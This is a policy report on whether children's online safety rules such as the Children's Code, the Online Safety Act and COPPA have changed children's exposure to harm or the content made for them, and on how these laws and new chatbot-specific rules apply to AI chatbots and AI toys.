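| Bullying content | Ofcom | 58% | 62% | Up |
| Content that was inappropriate and upset or scared them | Ofcom | 29% | 24% | Down |
| Always or mostly happy that what they saw suited their age | Ofcom | 81% | 74% | Down |

The results are mixed. Ofcom suggests that the fall in upsetting content may reflect a decline in the worst material, but cautions that children may misremember how they felt. Two of its other results count against such a decline. Exposure to the most harmful kinds of content (pornography and material about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders) did not fall, and fewer children were happy with what they saw.

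The two surveys also had conflicting results on hate. Internet Matters found that hate speech fell over a year, while Ofcom found that the share of 11- and 12-year-olds who had seen hateful content rose from 42% to 54% in about eight months. Both results could be right, because the surveys cover different ages and periods and use differently worded questions.

With samples the size of Ofcom's, chance alone could move a figure of 30% by about three percentage points either way, so the tracker could have missed a small improvement but probably not a large one. The Act expects services to prevent children from seeing the most harmful content at all. If the large platforms had achieved that by December 2025, the figure for that content should have fallen substantially.

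The broader 73% figure is less informative. Ofcom's list of harmful content includes bullying, which covers deliberately spoiling an online game and leaving someone out of a chat. A child who saw one such incident in four weeks counts the same as a child who saw violent videos every night. A platform could halve the harmful posts in its feed and barely change this figure, because most children would still see at least one.

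Ofcom published a further result on 22 October 2026 in its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), the first in a series that the Act requires at least every three years. The share of children who encountered harmful content had not changed significantly in the first nine months of the duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). Ofcom also found no new evidence that the effects on children had become more or less severe. The news agency headline *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (William, 2026) goes further than this finding allows, because exposure might have risen without the law, in which case a flat trend would mean that the law had helped.

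Ofcom also follows a panel of children, whose accounts help explain the figures. Eighteen children aged 8 to 17 took part in each of four waves between March 2025 and February 2026. They kept online diaries for three days a month, and most also gave interviews. In Ofcom's *Children’s Online Insights Panel* (2026), two 12-year-olds said that TikTok's "Not Interested" button had improved what they saw. Others described ways around age checks and screen-time limits, or complained that platforms were slow to act on reports. One 12-year-old described a group chat so cruel to a girl at her school that teachers threatened to call the police.

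The panel can't reveal a trend. It is too small, and the researchers deliberately chose children who were very active online.

### Wellbeing and time online

Internet Matters also measures the good and bad effects of being online on children's health, feelings, friendships and development, and both have increased. In 2025, 64% of children said being online was important for meeting people who became good friends, up from 50% in 2022. But 40% had turned down chances to socialise in person to stay online, up from 29% a year earlier.

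A change in the sample may explain some of this 11-point jump in one year. About a third of the children surveyed in 2025 had special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help, compared with 23% in 2024. Internet Matters adjusts its results for age, sex, region and deprivation, but not for these needs and conditions. Children who have them report more harm than others (79% compared with 63%). But if their share of the sample had stayed at its 2024 level, the overall harm figure for 2025 would have been about 67% instead of 68%, so the trend in harm would still have been flat.

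Changes in time online also complicate the comparison. Children reported 23 hours a week in 2025, up from 16 in 2022, but five of those hours were spent on AI tools and livestreams, which the earlier surveys had not asked about. Without those, the increase is about two hours. Among the quarter of children who spent the most time online, 80% reported harm, compared with 52% of the quarter who spent the least. An unchanged share of children reporting harm could therefore mean that each hour online has become slightly safer. However, heavy users may report more harm for other reasons, such as being older.

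### Why the surveys can't isolate a law's effect

The Online Safety Act's duties began on the same day throughout the UK, so researchers have no group of British children outside the law to use for comparison.

Other laws and product changes overlap with the Act, as they do with the Children's Code. Events also affect what children see, and one widely shared video can expose many children to violence even if a platform's protections have improved. One of Ofcom's two surveys came before the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and the other came after it. A 17-year-old boy told Ofcom that footage of the shooting had appeared in his TikTok feed.

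These surveys also mostly measure things that the Children's Code does not directly address. The code governs data, so its most direct benefits would be less contact from strangers, fewer children sharing their location and less use of children's data for profiling. Ofcom's tracker measures harmful content, which the Online Safety Act covers. Internet Matters asks about contact from people the child doesn't know, which 28% of children reported in 2025. But its comparable surveys begin in 2022, after companies had made most of their changes for the code. Its 2021 survey included no 16-year-olds and used a substantially different questionnaire.

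All these figures also depend on what children remember and choose to say. A child who has learned in school what counts as bullying may report more of it, even if there is less. In Ofcom's tracker, the share of affected children who told an adult about harmful content rose from 10% to 15%. This is probably good for the children, but it may also mean they were becoming more alert to harm, which would raise the reported figures. Children also can't report what they never see, such as a company building a profile of them.

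The worst harms are too rare for surveys of this size to reliably detect changes in them. Suppose one child in 1,000 suffers a particular kind of serious exploitation each year, and a new rule halves that rate. A survey of 1,600 children would find, on average, one or two cases before the rule and about one afterwards, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 47,000 children in each survey. Even then, many victims might not disclose what had happened. Police and hospital records are better suited to tracking such harms, though they also miss unreported cases.

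### What researchers know about cause and effect

It would be easier to predict what a design code could achieve if researchers knew how much social media harms children and which features cause the harm. They know less about this than public debate often suggests. The British government asked 14 academics to review the evidence and published their conclusions in January 2026 as DSIT's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children*.

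The academics examined seven systematic reviews, which gather and assess earlier research, and rated only one as high quality. Most of the studies in those reviews were also poor. Teenagers who spent more time on social media tended to report slightly worse mental health. That could be because social media harms them, because unhappy teenagers use it more, or because something else, such as family circumstances, affects both. Some studies that followed teenagers over time found that heavier use came before a decline in mental health. This makes it less likely that the decline caused the heavier use, but it doesn't rule out that something else caused both.

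The academics found no experiment that reduced healthy teenagers' time on social media and measured the effect on their mental health. They also found no systematic reviews of how time on smartphones or AI chat apps affects teenagers' mental health. Evidence on school phone restrictions was somewhat better. The restrictions improved behaviour in school more consistently than they improved wellbeing, which also depends on what happens at home.

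None of this shows that social media is harmless, because the academics were looking for average effects across all children. They treat severe harm to individuals, such as sexual exploitation, as a separate and urgent problem. A rule that prevents a few hundred cases of exploitation could be worth having even if average wellbeing stays the same. But the evidence is too weak to infer better mental health from a fall in screen time.

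The academics' review covered time online and the content children see, not the effects of regulation, so it doesn't show whether the Children's Code or COPPA changed children's sleep, mental health or contact with strangers. In the UK government's *Beyond the headlines* (June 2026), the Government Chief Scientific Adviser wrote that there were no robust long-term data on how digital technology affects children. The adviser argued that the government should still act but must evaluate the policies it adopts.

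### Do the rules fail, or have companies not yet followed them?

A flat trend could mean that the rules don't protect children even when companies follow them, or that companies have not yet followed them.

Some evidence supports the more pessimistic reading. Companies had made some changes by the end of 2025. The share of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile who said a platform had asked them to prove their age rose from 41% to 51%, and facial scans became much more common, but exposure to the most harmful content stayed the same. However, an age check on a social media platform does not protect a 14-year-old who passes it honestly and then sees harmful videos in the feed.

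The best evidence for the other reading concerns feeds. Of the children in Ofcom's tracker who had seen harmful content, 35% said they came across it while scrolling through their feed, a larger share than for any other route. On TikTok the figure was 57%. *Ofcom warns TikTok and YouTube remain unsafe for children* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the two platforms still had not committed to significant changes and maintained that their feeds were already safe, which Ofcom disputes. Snapchat, Roblox and Meta did agree to new measures against grooming. Snapchat had begun to introduce its measures by 6 November, according to a notice listed in Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*. Snapchat's changes came too late to have affected any of these survey results.

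People who helped to shape the Online Safety Act mostly blame how Ofcom has applied it. *The Online Safety Act* (2026), published by the Communications and Digital Committee, includes their evidence to the House of Lords on 3 November. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former minister, said the law allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft bill, argued that Ofcom had read its powers too narrowly by denying that platforms must actively look for illegal content. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work inspired the Act's approach, said the codes had arrived late and enforcement was only beginning. By then Ofcom had opened investigations into companies responsible for more than 90 services, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

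These witnesses have a reason to blame the regulator more readily than the law. Wright admitted to "a sense of parental responsibility" for the Act. He also suggested that online harms are multiplying, so that keeping them from getting worse may be an achievement. He may be right, but British surveys alone can't test this, because they don't show what would have happened without the Act.

Slow implementation is the better explanation for why feeds still contain harmful content, because the largest video platforms had not made the changes that Ofcom wanted. This only partly defends the rules, since they cannot protect children while companies resist them, and the Children's Code has been enforceable for more than five years without much visible effect on feeds.

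### An experiment that could settle it

A staggered roll-out could separate the two explanations. Suppose Ofcom and a large platform want to know whether blocking messages from strangers protects teenagers. They divide the country into 200 areas and draw lots to decide when the block starts in each, adding 50 areas every three months. Every teenager has the protection by the end of the year, and until then the areas still waiting provide a comparison group.

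Before the roll-out begins, independent testers open accounts as teenagers and as adult strangers to confirm that the block works. The researchers then use difference-in-differences:

effect = (change where the block is on) − (change where it is not yet on)

For example, the share of teenagers who receive unwanted messages might fall from 28% to 20% in the areas with the block, and from 28% to 25% in the others. The estimated effect would be a fall of five percentage points, because the share would probably have fallen by three points anyway. News events, school holidays and national laws would affect both groups, so they would largely cancel out.

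A trial that assigned teenagers to groups, rather than letting participants choose as the British family pilots did, could show whether a block that works in testing helps them. If it makes no difference, the rule itself is flawed. If it helps, regulators should concentrate on making companies adopt it.

The researchers would need to include every teenager in an area, including those whose accounts list an adult's birthdate, because a protection that misses them is less useful. They should also ask about other apps, in case the strangers move elsewhere. Assigning whole areas instead of individual accounts reduces the risk that one teenager's protection affects a classmate in the comparison group. Message logs could cover far more teenagers than a survey, and regular questionnaires could measure sleep and mood.

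Companies already run experiments on their products routinely. The January study suggests that regulators explore ways to make companies measure outcomes that matter to society, such as users' mood, during those experiments and share the results. It also recommends studying natural experiments, in which an event such as a new law affects some people and not others. Australia's under-16 ban is one, and Britain's will be another. But bans take children off a platform, so studying them can't show whether a design code makes the platform safer for children who stay.

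## Did the rules reduce what is made for children?

In the two cases researchers have studied most closely, restricting advertising to children led people to make less for them. Children's channels on YouTube released 18% fewer videos after a COPPA settlement. Developers of children's games for Android became about a third less likely to release a new game in a given month. In both cases the platform seems to have gone further than COPPA required, so the law is only partly responsible. It is also unclear whether children lost anything they needed.

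### What YouTube changed in January 2020

Before 2020, a child watching nursery rhymes on YouTube could see adverts based on what someone had watched earlier on the same device. The FTC and New York's attorney general alleged that YouTube tracked viewers of children's channels this way without their parents' consent. According to the FTC, YouTube told the toy company Mattel that it was "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11", but told an advertising company that it had no users under 13. In September 2019, Google and YouTube agreed to pay $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York.

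The settlement also required YouTube to let channel owners identify which of their content is for children. Collins writes in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids’ Privacy* that some of the settlement's terms went beyond what COPPA requires.

Since January 2020, YouTube has treated everyone who watches a video marked "made for kids" as a child, whatever their age. It removed personalised adverts from these videos, along with comments, live chat, notifications and the option to save them to a playlist. Advertisers could still choose which topics or channels to advertise on. The changes applied worldwide, to both old and new videos. YouTube also stopped using personal data to recommend these videos. COPPA lets companies use some identifiers to personalise content without a parent's consent, so YouTube may not have needed to make this last change.

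Creators feared for their income and called the change the "COPPAcalypse". YouTube's chief executive acknowledged it would have "a significant business impact" on them and promised $100 million over three years for original children's content (Wojcicki, *An update on kids and data protection on YouTube*).

### Fewer videos, and fewer original ones

*COPPAcalypse* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) followed 5,066 popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020 to measure the effect. Before the settlement, 697 of them released only children's videos, 597 released a mixture, and 3,772 released no children's videos. The study used difference-in-differences, with the last group as the comparison.

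The published version of *COPPAcalypse* differs slightly from the March 2024 working paper on the quality of the videos:

| Change at children's channels | Published version | Working paper |
|---|---|---|
| Videos released | −18% | −18% |
| Proportion of original content | −9% | −11% |
| Proportion with manual captions | −28% | −27% |
| Viewers' ratings (likes per view) | −9% | −10% |
| Views | −20% | −20% |

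The researchers counted a video as original if less than half of its transcript repeated the channel's earlier videos. Together, the published falls in output and originality work out to roughly a quarter fewer original videos. But recycled material isn't always worse for a child, and parents may have wanted more compilations once they could no longer make playlists.

The Program on Economics & Privacy's *New Publication* (2023) gave earlier figures of 13% for output and 22% for views. The change from 13% to 18% seems to come from a correction to the arithmetic. Channels release nothing in some weeks, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers analysed the logarithm of one plus the number of videos. Their estimate was −0.129, which Johnson and colleagues at first treated as a fall of about 13%. But adding one makes the percentage fall look smaller than it is. For a channel that releases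 two videos a week, the estimate means that three (two plus one) falls to 2.64. Subtracting the one leaves 1.64 videos, or 18% fewer than two.

Small channels lost the most. In the working paper, the smallest quarter of children's channels released 24% fewer videos and lost 36% of their views. The largest quarter released 11% fewer videos, but their views did not change significantly. Total viewing of children's videos probably fell by much less than the 20% average across channels, because the largest channels attract far more viewers.

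About 17.5% of children's channels released nothing in 2020, compared with 5% of channels that made no children's videos. Of the channels that had made both children's and other videos, 36% stopped releasing children's videos. Some of these channels may have relabelled borderline videos as being for older viewers, in which case the 36% figure overstates how much children lost.

The main result holds up well. Advertisers may have moved their money to the comparison channels, which would exaggerate the gap, but the researchers found an almost identical fall in output when they instead used children's channels from the previous year as the comparison. A sample of 73,354 channels from around the world also gave similar results.

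The study can't separate the effects of losing ad income from those of losing notifications and personalised recommendations. This matters because a regulator could restrict one and allow the other. One creator told the researchers that ad prices had fallen by 73%. If that was typical, most creators kept working for much less ad income, perhaps because they had other income or could reuse old material.

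### Google's ban on targeted adverts in children's games

In May 2019, Google announced a ban on targeted advertising in children's Android apps, which took effect that September. COPPA allows such advertising with a parent's consent, but Google's ban made no exception for consent.

*Ban Targeted Advertising* (Kircher and Foerderer, 2024) compared games rated for ages 10 and over, which the ban covered, with games rated for ages 13 and over, which it did not. It matched 2,917 games in each group on features such as genre, popularity and price, and followed them from June 2018 to March 2020. A separate analysis of new releases compared 198 developers affected by the ban with 198 who were not.

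| Estimated chance | Without the ban | With the ban | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A game gets new features in a given month | 4.8% | 4.0% | −17% |
| A game has left the store by March 2020 | 24.7% | 27.4% | +11% |
| A developer releases a new game in a given month | 27.0% | 17.2% | −36% |

The 36% figure for new games is the least certain because it comes from only 198 affected developers. It falls to about 32% after adjusting for differences between developers. *Ban Targeted Advertising* applies the 36% to all 54,038 developers with children's games and estimates a loss of 65,712 new games a year. That is a large extrapolation, especially as the ban affected some kinds of developer much more than others.

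The effect on updates was modest in absolute terms. The researchers estimate that children's games missed 1,685 feature updates in ten months, or about one for every 72 games. When they included games with every age rating, the relative fall was 8% instead of 17%.

The ban did the most damage to developers who made only games it covered, whose games received 35% fewer feature updates. Feature updates fell by 33% for games from younger developers and by 23% for games from developers who had never charged for a game. Only the top tenth of games, by rating or popularity, received more updates. Kircher and Foerderer report in *Effects of Banning Targeted Advertising* that developers could not easily replace the lost income and that many found it unfeasible to start charging players.

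Developers who also made games for older players moved some of their effort to those games. If the comparison group included some of those games, the study would overstate the loss. However, comparisons with four other groups, including educational games that already followed the rules, still showed falls of 10% to 33%.

### Was the lost content worth having?

Economists would normally treat a fall in both supply and viewing as a loss to the audience. Johnson and colleagues accept this with reservations, because they did not measure what children gained in privacy and because watching less YouTube may be good for some children.

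The privacy gain from Google's rules for apps was probably substantial. Alomar and colleagues measured a large fall in tracking after a tightening of the rules that included the ban on targeted advertising. But their study counts data transfers and the games study counts updates and releases, so neither can show whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

The gain on YouTube is less clear. Google doesn't let advertisers target under-18s directly, but Medjkoune, Goga and Senechal (2023) showed that advertisers could exploit other targeting features to reach children. The restrictions also depend on videos being labelled as made for kids. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022) found that only about a quarter of the channels its researchers judged suitable for children were labelled as entirely made for kids. Other channels may have labelled individual videos, but any video without a label could still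 carry personalised adverts.

Fairplay, which helped bring the complaint against YouTube under an earlier name, disputes that fewer videos are a loss. Its *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids* argues that children need a limited amount of well-made, advert-free media and gain nothing from an ever-growing supply. It also points out that illegal advertising had paid for much of the earlier output. This is a good reason not to treat the number of videos in 2019 as the right amount.

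The restrictions reduced how much people made for children without favouring what was good for them. The share of original videos fell, and educational channels cut their output by about as much as other children's channels. The most popular games gained, but popularity is a poor guide to quality, since Krahl and colleagues found deceptive design in popular children's games. Fairplay's argument about quality would be more convincing if the worst videos had disappeared.

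The effect on children also depends on what they did instead of watching YouTube. They might have played outside or opened a less suitable app. The research that Johnson and colleagues cite on this covers adults, who replaced some of their YouTube viewing with other social media.

Some of the lost work might have survived with other funding. Fairplay wanted Google to spend its $100 million fund on ad-free media and to take less than its 45% share of creators' advertising sales. The Center for Digital Democracy, another complainant, blames Google for choosing a solution that burdened creators. MIPBlog's *Protection or prohibition* (2026) raises a broader industry worry, asking whether children's media is heading for market failure as more countries restrict children's access. If good children's media can't pay for itself under these rules, that is as much a reason for public or platform funding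 as for weaker rules.

### Services that leave or shut children out

A company can also respond to a rule by withdrawing its product. In September 2025, the image-sharing site Imgur blocked everyone in the UK, including adults. Its images disappeared from other websites there too, according to the BBC's *Imgur blocks access to UK users after regulator warned of fine*. The ICO had recently told Imgur's owner, MediaLab, that it planned to fine the company over its age checks and its use of children's data.

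*Imgur Blocks UK Users Over Age Verification* reports that the ICO called Imgur's withdrawal from the UK "a commercial decision". The ICO still fined Imgur's owner, MediaLab, £247,590, according to Biometric Update's *ICO hits Imgur owner with £250K fine for mishandling children’s data*. The ICO's *Imgur owner MediaLab fined over children's privacy failures* (2026) reports that for years Imgur had let children use the site without effective age checks and had used their data, which exposed them to harmful content.

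British users lost a service because of this dispute, but the law didn't require Imgur to leave. Imgur could have checked ages or given everyone a child's protections. The size of the fine doesn't explain the decision well, since Reddit's was about 58 times as large and Reddit told Smalley that it would keep working with the regulator. A company's decision to stay probably depends more on what the country is worth to it and on the continuing cost of compliance.

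It is hard to say how often regulation causes a withdrawal, and the ICO could not tell in its 2025 review. A list of departures would also leave out companies that never launch a product for children.

A company loses less revenue by barring only children than by leaving a country, because it keeps its adult customers. Barring children may be the right outcome if the product is dangerous for them. If the product is useful to them, they either lose it or lie about their age and use it without the protections meant for children.

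### What might happen with AI

Neither study covers AI, so any prediction about chatbots is an inference from videos and games. A fall in supply like the one on YouTube seems unlikely for general-purpose chatbots, because they generate their own answers and don't depend on thousands of people making children's videos for a share of advertising income. Kircher and Foerderer leave open whether their results apply to platforms that depend less on advertising.

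Small companies that build children's products on another company's AI model are probably an exception. A free tutoring app that relies on targeted adverts would have much the same problem as the game developers. A talking toy would be less affected, because the family has already paid for it.

Large chatbot companies are more likely to respond by excluding children. Children seldom pay for a chatbot themselves, but every conversation uses computing power. If a rule also requires age checks and safety testing, a company may find it cheaper to bar children than to build a version for them. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, has already restricted what minors can do on its service. Companies that sell to schools or families have more reason to keep children as users, and any company may want to win customers while they are young.

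If a company can escape its duties by simply writing "18 and over" in its terms, it has an incentive to exclude children only on paper. Regulators could reduce that incentive by basing the duties on whether children actually use the product, as the Children's Code does. The company must then either keep children out effectively or protect those who get in. To find out how companies respond, regulators could record which AI services admit minors before and after a rule takes effect, and survey children about which ones they still use.

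## Which AI services do the existing rules already cover?

About four in five British children use AI chatbots, and at least one existing law covers almost every chatbot they use. The Children's Code covers the most, because it applies whenever children are likely to use a service and the company uses their personal data. But it regulates data more than conversations, and the laws that deal with content don't cover many private conversations with chatbots.

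### How many children use chatbots, and for what

The latest British figures come from Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November and based on a survey of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. Among children who used chatbots, 35% did so daily. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) gives the 81% for all internet users aged 8 to 17, so the figure for children aged 8 to 10 is uncertain.

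American teenagers seem to use chatbots about as often as young people in Britain. Olunrewaju reports in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* that the Pew Research Center found 64% of American teenagers use chatbots and about three in ten do so daily. The comparable British figure is about 28% (35% of 81%).

Of British users aged 8 to 17, 53% had used a chatbot for schoolwork or homework, and 9% for company or someone to talk to. The 9% figure may be an underestimate, because a child who asks a chatbot why a friend has stopped speaking to them may not think of this as company.

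A child can ask a chatbot for help with a maths problem and then with a falling-out with a friend, all in one conversation. Any law that covers "companion" chatbots but not homework tools is therefore hard to apply, because the same product can be both.

### Applying the scope tests

| Product | Children's Code (UK) | Online Safety Act (UK) | COPPA (US) | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Yes, if a significant number of children use it | Yes, if it searches the web or lets users share content | Only for under-13s the company knows about | Data protection law and the AI Act |
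| Companion chatbot | Yes, even if its terms say 18 and over, when children use it in practice | Yes, if users share characters or it produces pornographic images; otherwise often no | Usually only for under-13s the company knows about | Data protection law and the AI Act |
| Chatbot inside a social app | Yes | Yes for the app, but not for every private reply | Usually only for under-13s the company knows about | As above, plus the Digital Services Act |
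| AI toy | Yes, if it connects to the internet | Usually no, unless it searches the web | Yes, because it is directed to children | Data protection law and the AI Act; new toy rules from 2030 |

The Children's Code covers all four products because they all use personal data. A chatbot company links messages to an account or a device, and children type in details about their lives. The ICO's *'Likely to be accessed' by children* tells even adult-only services to decide whether children are likely to use them. The newer statutory duty to consider children's "higher protection matters" uses the same test. According to Mondaq, this duty requires a company to consider that children may know less about the risks of data use and that their needs change as they develop.

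Whether the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on what the chatbot can do. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. DSIT, the technology department, believes the Act already covers most of the chatbots children use most, presumably because popular chatbots search the web.

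Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover everything the chatbot writes. Ofcom (2026) said in a February statement that a private reply involving no web search is generally exempt unless users can share it with each other or it is pornographic. Suppose a 13-year-old asks a chatbot with no sharing feature two questions about dieting, and the chatbot searches the web only for the first. The Act's protections would apply to the first answer but probably not to the second, and the child might not notice any difference.

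This limit affected Ofcom's response to Grok, xAI's chatbot. In January 2026, Ofcom began investigating the social platform X after reports that people were using Grok there to create and share sexual images of real people, including children. But it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images.

The Act's rules on pornography give Ofcom another way to regulate companion chatbots. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the age checks of Novi, whose companion chatbot had 100,000 to 300,000 monthly users in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). But the rules cover images, video and audio, so they don't apply to a chatbot that only writes sexual messages.

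### What COPPA adds on AI training

COPPA covers AI toys most clearly, because a talking bear is directed to children and a recording of a child's voice is personal information. Most chatbot companies set a minimum age of 13, and many rely mainly on users to declare their age, as Olunrewaju notes. They therefore have COPPA duties only towards children under 13 they know about. It is unclear whether a company has "actual knowledge" when a child types "I'm nine" and no employee reads the message.

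The COPPA rule requires a company to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. When the FTC amended the rule in 2025, it said that disclosing data to train or develop AI is not integral.

For example, a maths tutoring app for children might send each question to another company's AI model. The app can't work without sending the question, so ordinary consent is enough. If the model's owner also wants to train future models on the child's questions, the app must ask the parent separately, and the parent can refuse and still use the app. The separate consent requirement doesn't apply to a company that trains its own model on data it collected itself. It still needs ordinary consent, but a parent may have to accept the training to get the product. The largest AI companies run their own models, so the requirement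 restricts their suppliers and customers more than it restricts their own use of children's chats.

### The EU and AI toys

The EU's data protection law applies to chatbots much as the British version does. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million, partly for failing to check users' ages. The Digital Services Act's protections for minors apply to online platforms, where users publish content for others, so they fit a chatbot inside a social network better than a standalone one.

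The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age in ways that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. This could cover a companion chatbot that manipulates a lonely child. But a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the likely harm, which is much harder than checking whether a setting is on. The Act also requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

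The EU has new rules for toys too, but they will not fully apply until August 2030. They will cover Northern Ireland but not the rest of the UK. Manufacturers will have to consider children's particular vulnerabilities when they assess connected and AI toys, which could include risks to mental health, according to SCL's *UK government calls for evidence over toy safety reforms* (2026). MediaLaws' *Talking Toys* points out that the regulation adds no new rules on AI itself and refers to the AI Act instead.

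The standards body BSI (2026) surveyed 1,000 British parents. More than half said they would let a child use AI toys or devices unsupervised, though only 46% thought their child could tell AI from a human.

The Children's Code already applies to the data AI toys collect. ICO's *Connected toys and devices* tells companies to explain who will process the data and to have proper contracts with any supplier that provides the online functions. But the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* says that researchers choosing a toy to study found many with unclear or incomplete privacy information. For privacy information, at least, the problem seems to be poor compliance more than a gap in the law.

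### Rules written for chatbots

Legislators have also begun to write rules specifically for chatbots. The main British and American ones borrow from several older models.

| Rule | Main requirement | Closest older model | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK decision on sexualised chatbots (June 2026) | Keep under-18s off services that mainly offer sexualised content; no sexual role-play features for children elsewhere | Minimum-age ban, plus a design code | Awaiting regulations |
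| UK decision on breaks (July 2026) | Regular breaks for all under-18s | Design code | Awaiting regulations |
| UK proposal on illegal content | Bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act | Content regulation | Consultation open until 26 January 2027 |
| California's SB 243 | Suicide-prevention protocol; break reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors | Design code, with a knowledge test like COPPA's | In force since January 2026 |
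| New York's AI companion law | Suicide-prevention protocol; regular reminders that the chatbot is not human | Consumer protection | In force since November 2025 |
| GUARD Act (US Senate) | Ban companion chatbots for minors; verify users' ages | Minimum-age ban | Bill |
| CHAT Act (US Senate) | Parental consent for minors to use companion chatbots | COPPA | Bill |

The British decisions of June and July would fill some of the gaps in the Online Safety Act. For example, the rule on sexual role-play would cover text that the pornography rules miss. DSIT will work with experts to decide how long and how frequent breaks should be. (A later section covers whether breaks are likely to work.) It will exempt chatbots typically used for business or customer service, and has promised to introduce the regulations by July 2027. It is also considering banning children from some chatbots that give harmful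 mental health advice, if other measures are not enough.

DSIT justifies the breaks partly by citing its consultation. In it, 80% of people who answered the full version and 68% of the 16- to 21-year-olds who answered the children's version thought chatbots carry particular risks when they mimic friendship. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures may not reflect public opinion. The figures also measure concern about the risks, not whether breaks would reduce them.

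A separate proposal would bring standalone chatbots under the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content. In the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), published on 8 December, ministers ask which services to include and what to require of them. The consultation also covers image generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

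This would help with child sexual abuse images and encouragement of suicide, which are illegal. The consultation is about illegal content, so this would do less about material that is legal but bad for children, such as tips for hiding an eating disorder from parents. The Act already requires covered services to protect children from some of that material.

California's SB 243 comes closer to a design code because it requires companies to change the product itself. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for the minor or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. These protections depend on the company knowing that the user is a minor, which is also COPPA's main weakness,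 but the law's suicide-prevention protocol covers all users. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The GUARD Act would keep minors off companion chatbots, and the CHAT Act would make their access depend on a parent, so neither Senate bill follows the design-code model. Olunrewaju describes state laws as emerging in the absence of a federal framework. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new session begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

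Supporters of design codes have started to cover chatbots in their bills. The campaign group behind several of these bills reports in the Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* that it has updated its model bill to cover chatbots that try to elicit feelings of intimacy.

### What regulators have done so far

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement, enforce their age limits and use what people tell the chatbots. The FTC used a power meant for research, so the inquiry can't itself lead to a penalty, but it can produce evidence that outsiders can't otherwise get.

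The ICO's largest intervention on AI concerned personal data generally, not children specifically. In October 2026 it announced that ten developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had made or promised changes to how they handle personal data. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that these include clearer explanations of how the companies use data, better ways for people to exercise their data rights and tougher checks on safeguards. Children may benefit as other users do, but the published descriptions include no separate defaults for children and no limits on what a company may infer about them.

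How the ICO chose the companies helps explain this. It selected 11 developers for their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). The programme dealt mainly with how companies build models, and its criteria did not include how many children use the products. The eleventh company was xAI, whose review the ICO paused when it opened a formal investigation into Grok.

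The ICO's work on the Children's Code has mostly not covered chatbots. Its *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2025) describes work on social media and video platforms, and names ten mobile games as the next subject. The ICO also had a programme for AI developers, but it was not about children. The ICO has since named the growing personalisation of chatbots, including those for role-play and companionship, as a priority.

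In October 2023, the ICO issued a preliminary notice to Snap over its assessment of the risks that Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, posed to users, including 13- to 17-year-olds. Snap revised the assessment, and the ICO closed the case in 2024. The case shows that the ICO can apply data protection law to a chatbot that children use, but it doesn't show that the chatbot became safer.

Ofcom is still gathering evidence. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) announced research on AI chatbot services in connection with its Online Safety Act duties.

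### Would enforcing the Children's Code be enough?

In *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms*, 5Rights Foundation argues that the Children's Code can protect children from AI if the ICO enforces it fully. The group says the code can make companies collect less data, stop profiling and manipulating children, and set protective defaults. It notes that the ICO had not confirmed any service as fully compliant.

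The Grok investigations support part of this argument. The ICO opened a formal investigation into xAI's use of personal data and its safeguards against harmful images, while Ofcom could not investigate how the standalone service created illegal images. The ICO can also ask how a company uses a child's messages without having to prove that its chatbot is a search engine or a social network.

The opposing view is that the existing laws were designed for a different problem. In *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, the law firm Katten asks whether the Online Safety Act, written mainly for content that users post, can deal with AI-generated abuse or whether new legislation is needed. A similar question applies to the Children's Code, because a chatbot can harm a child without building a profile of them, for example by giving dangerous medical advice in its first reply.

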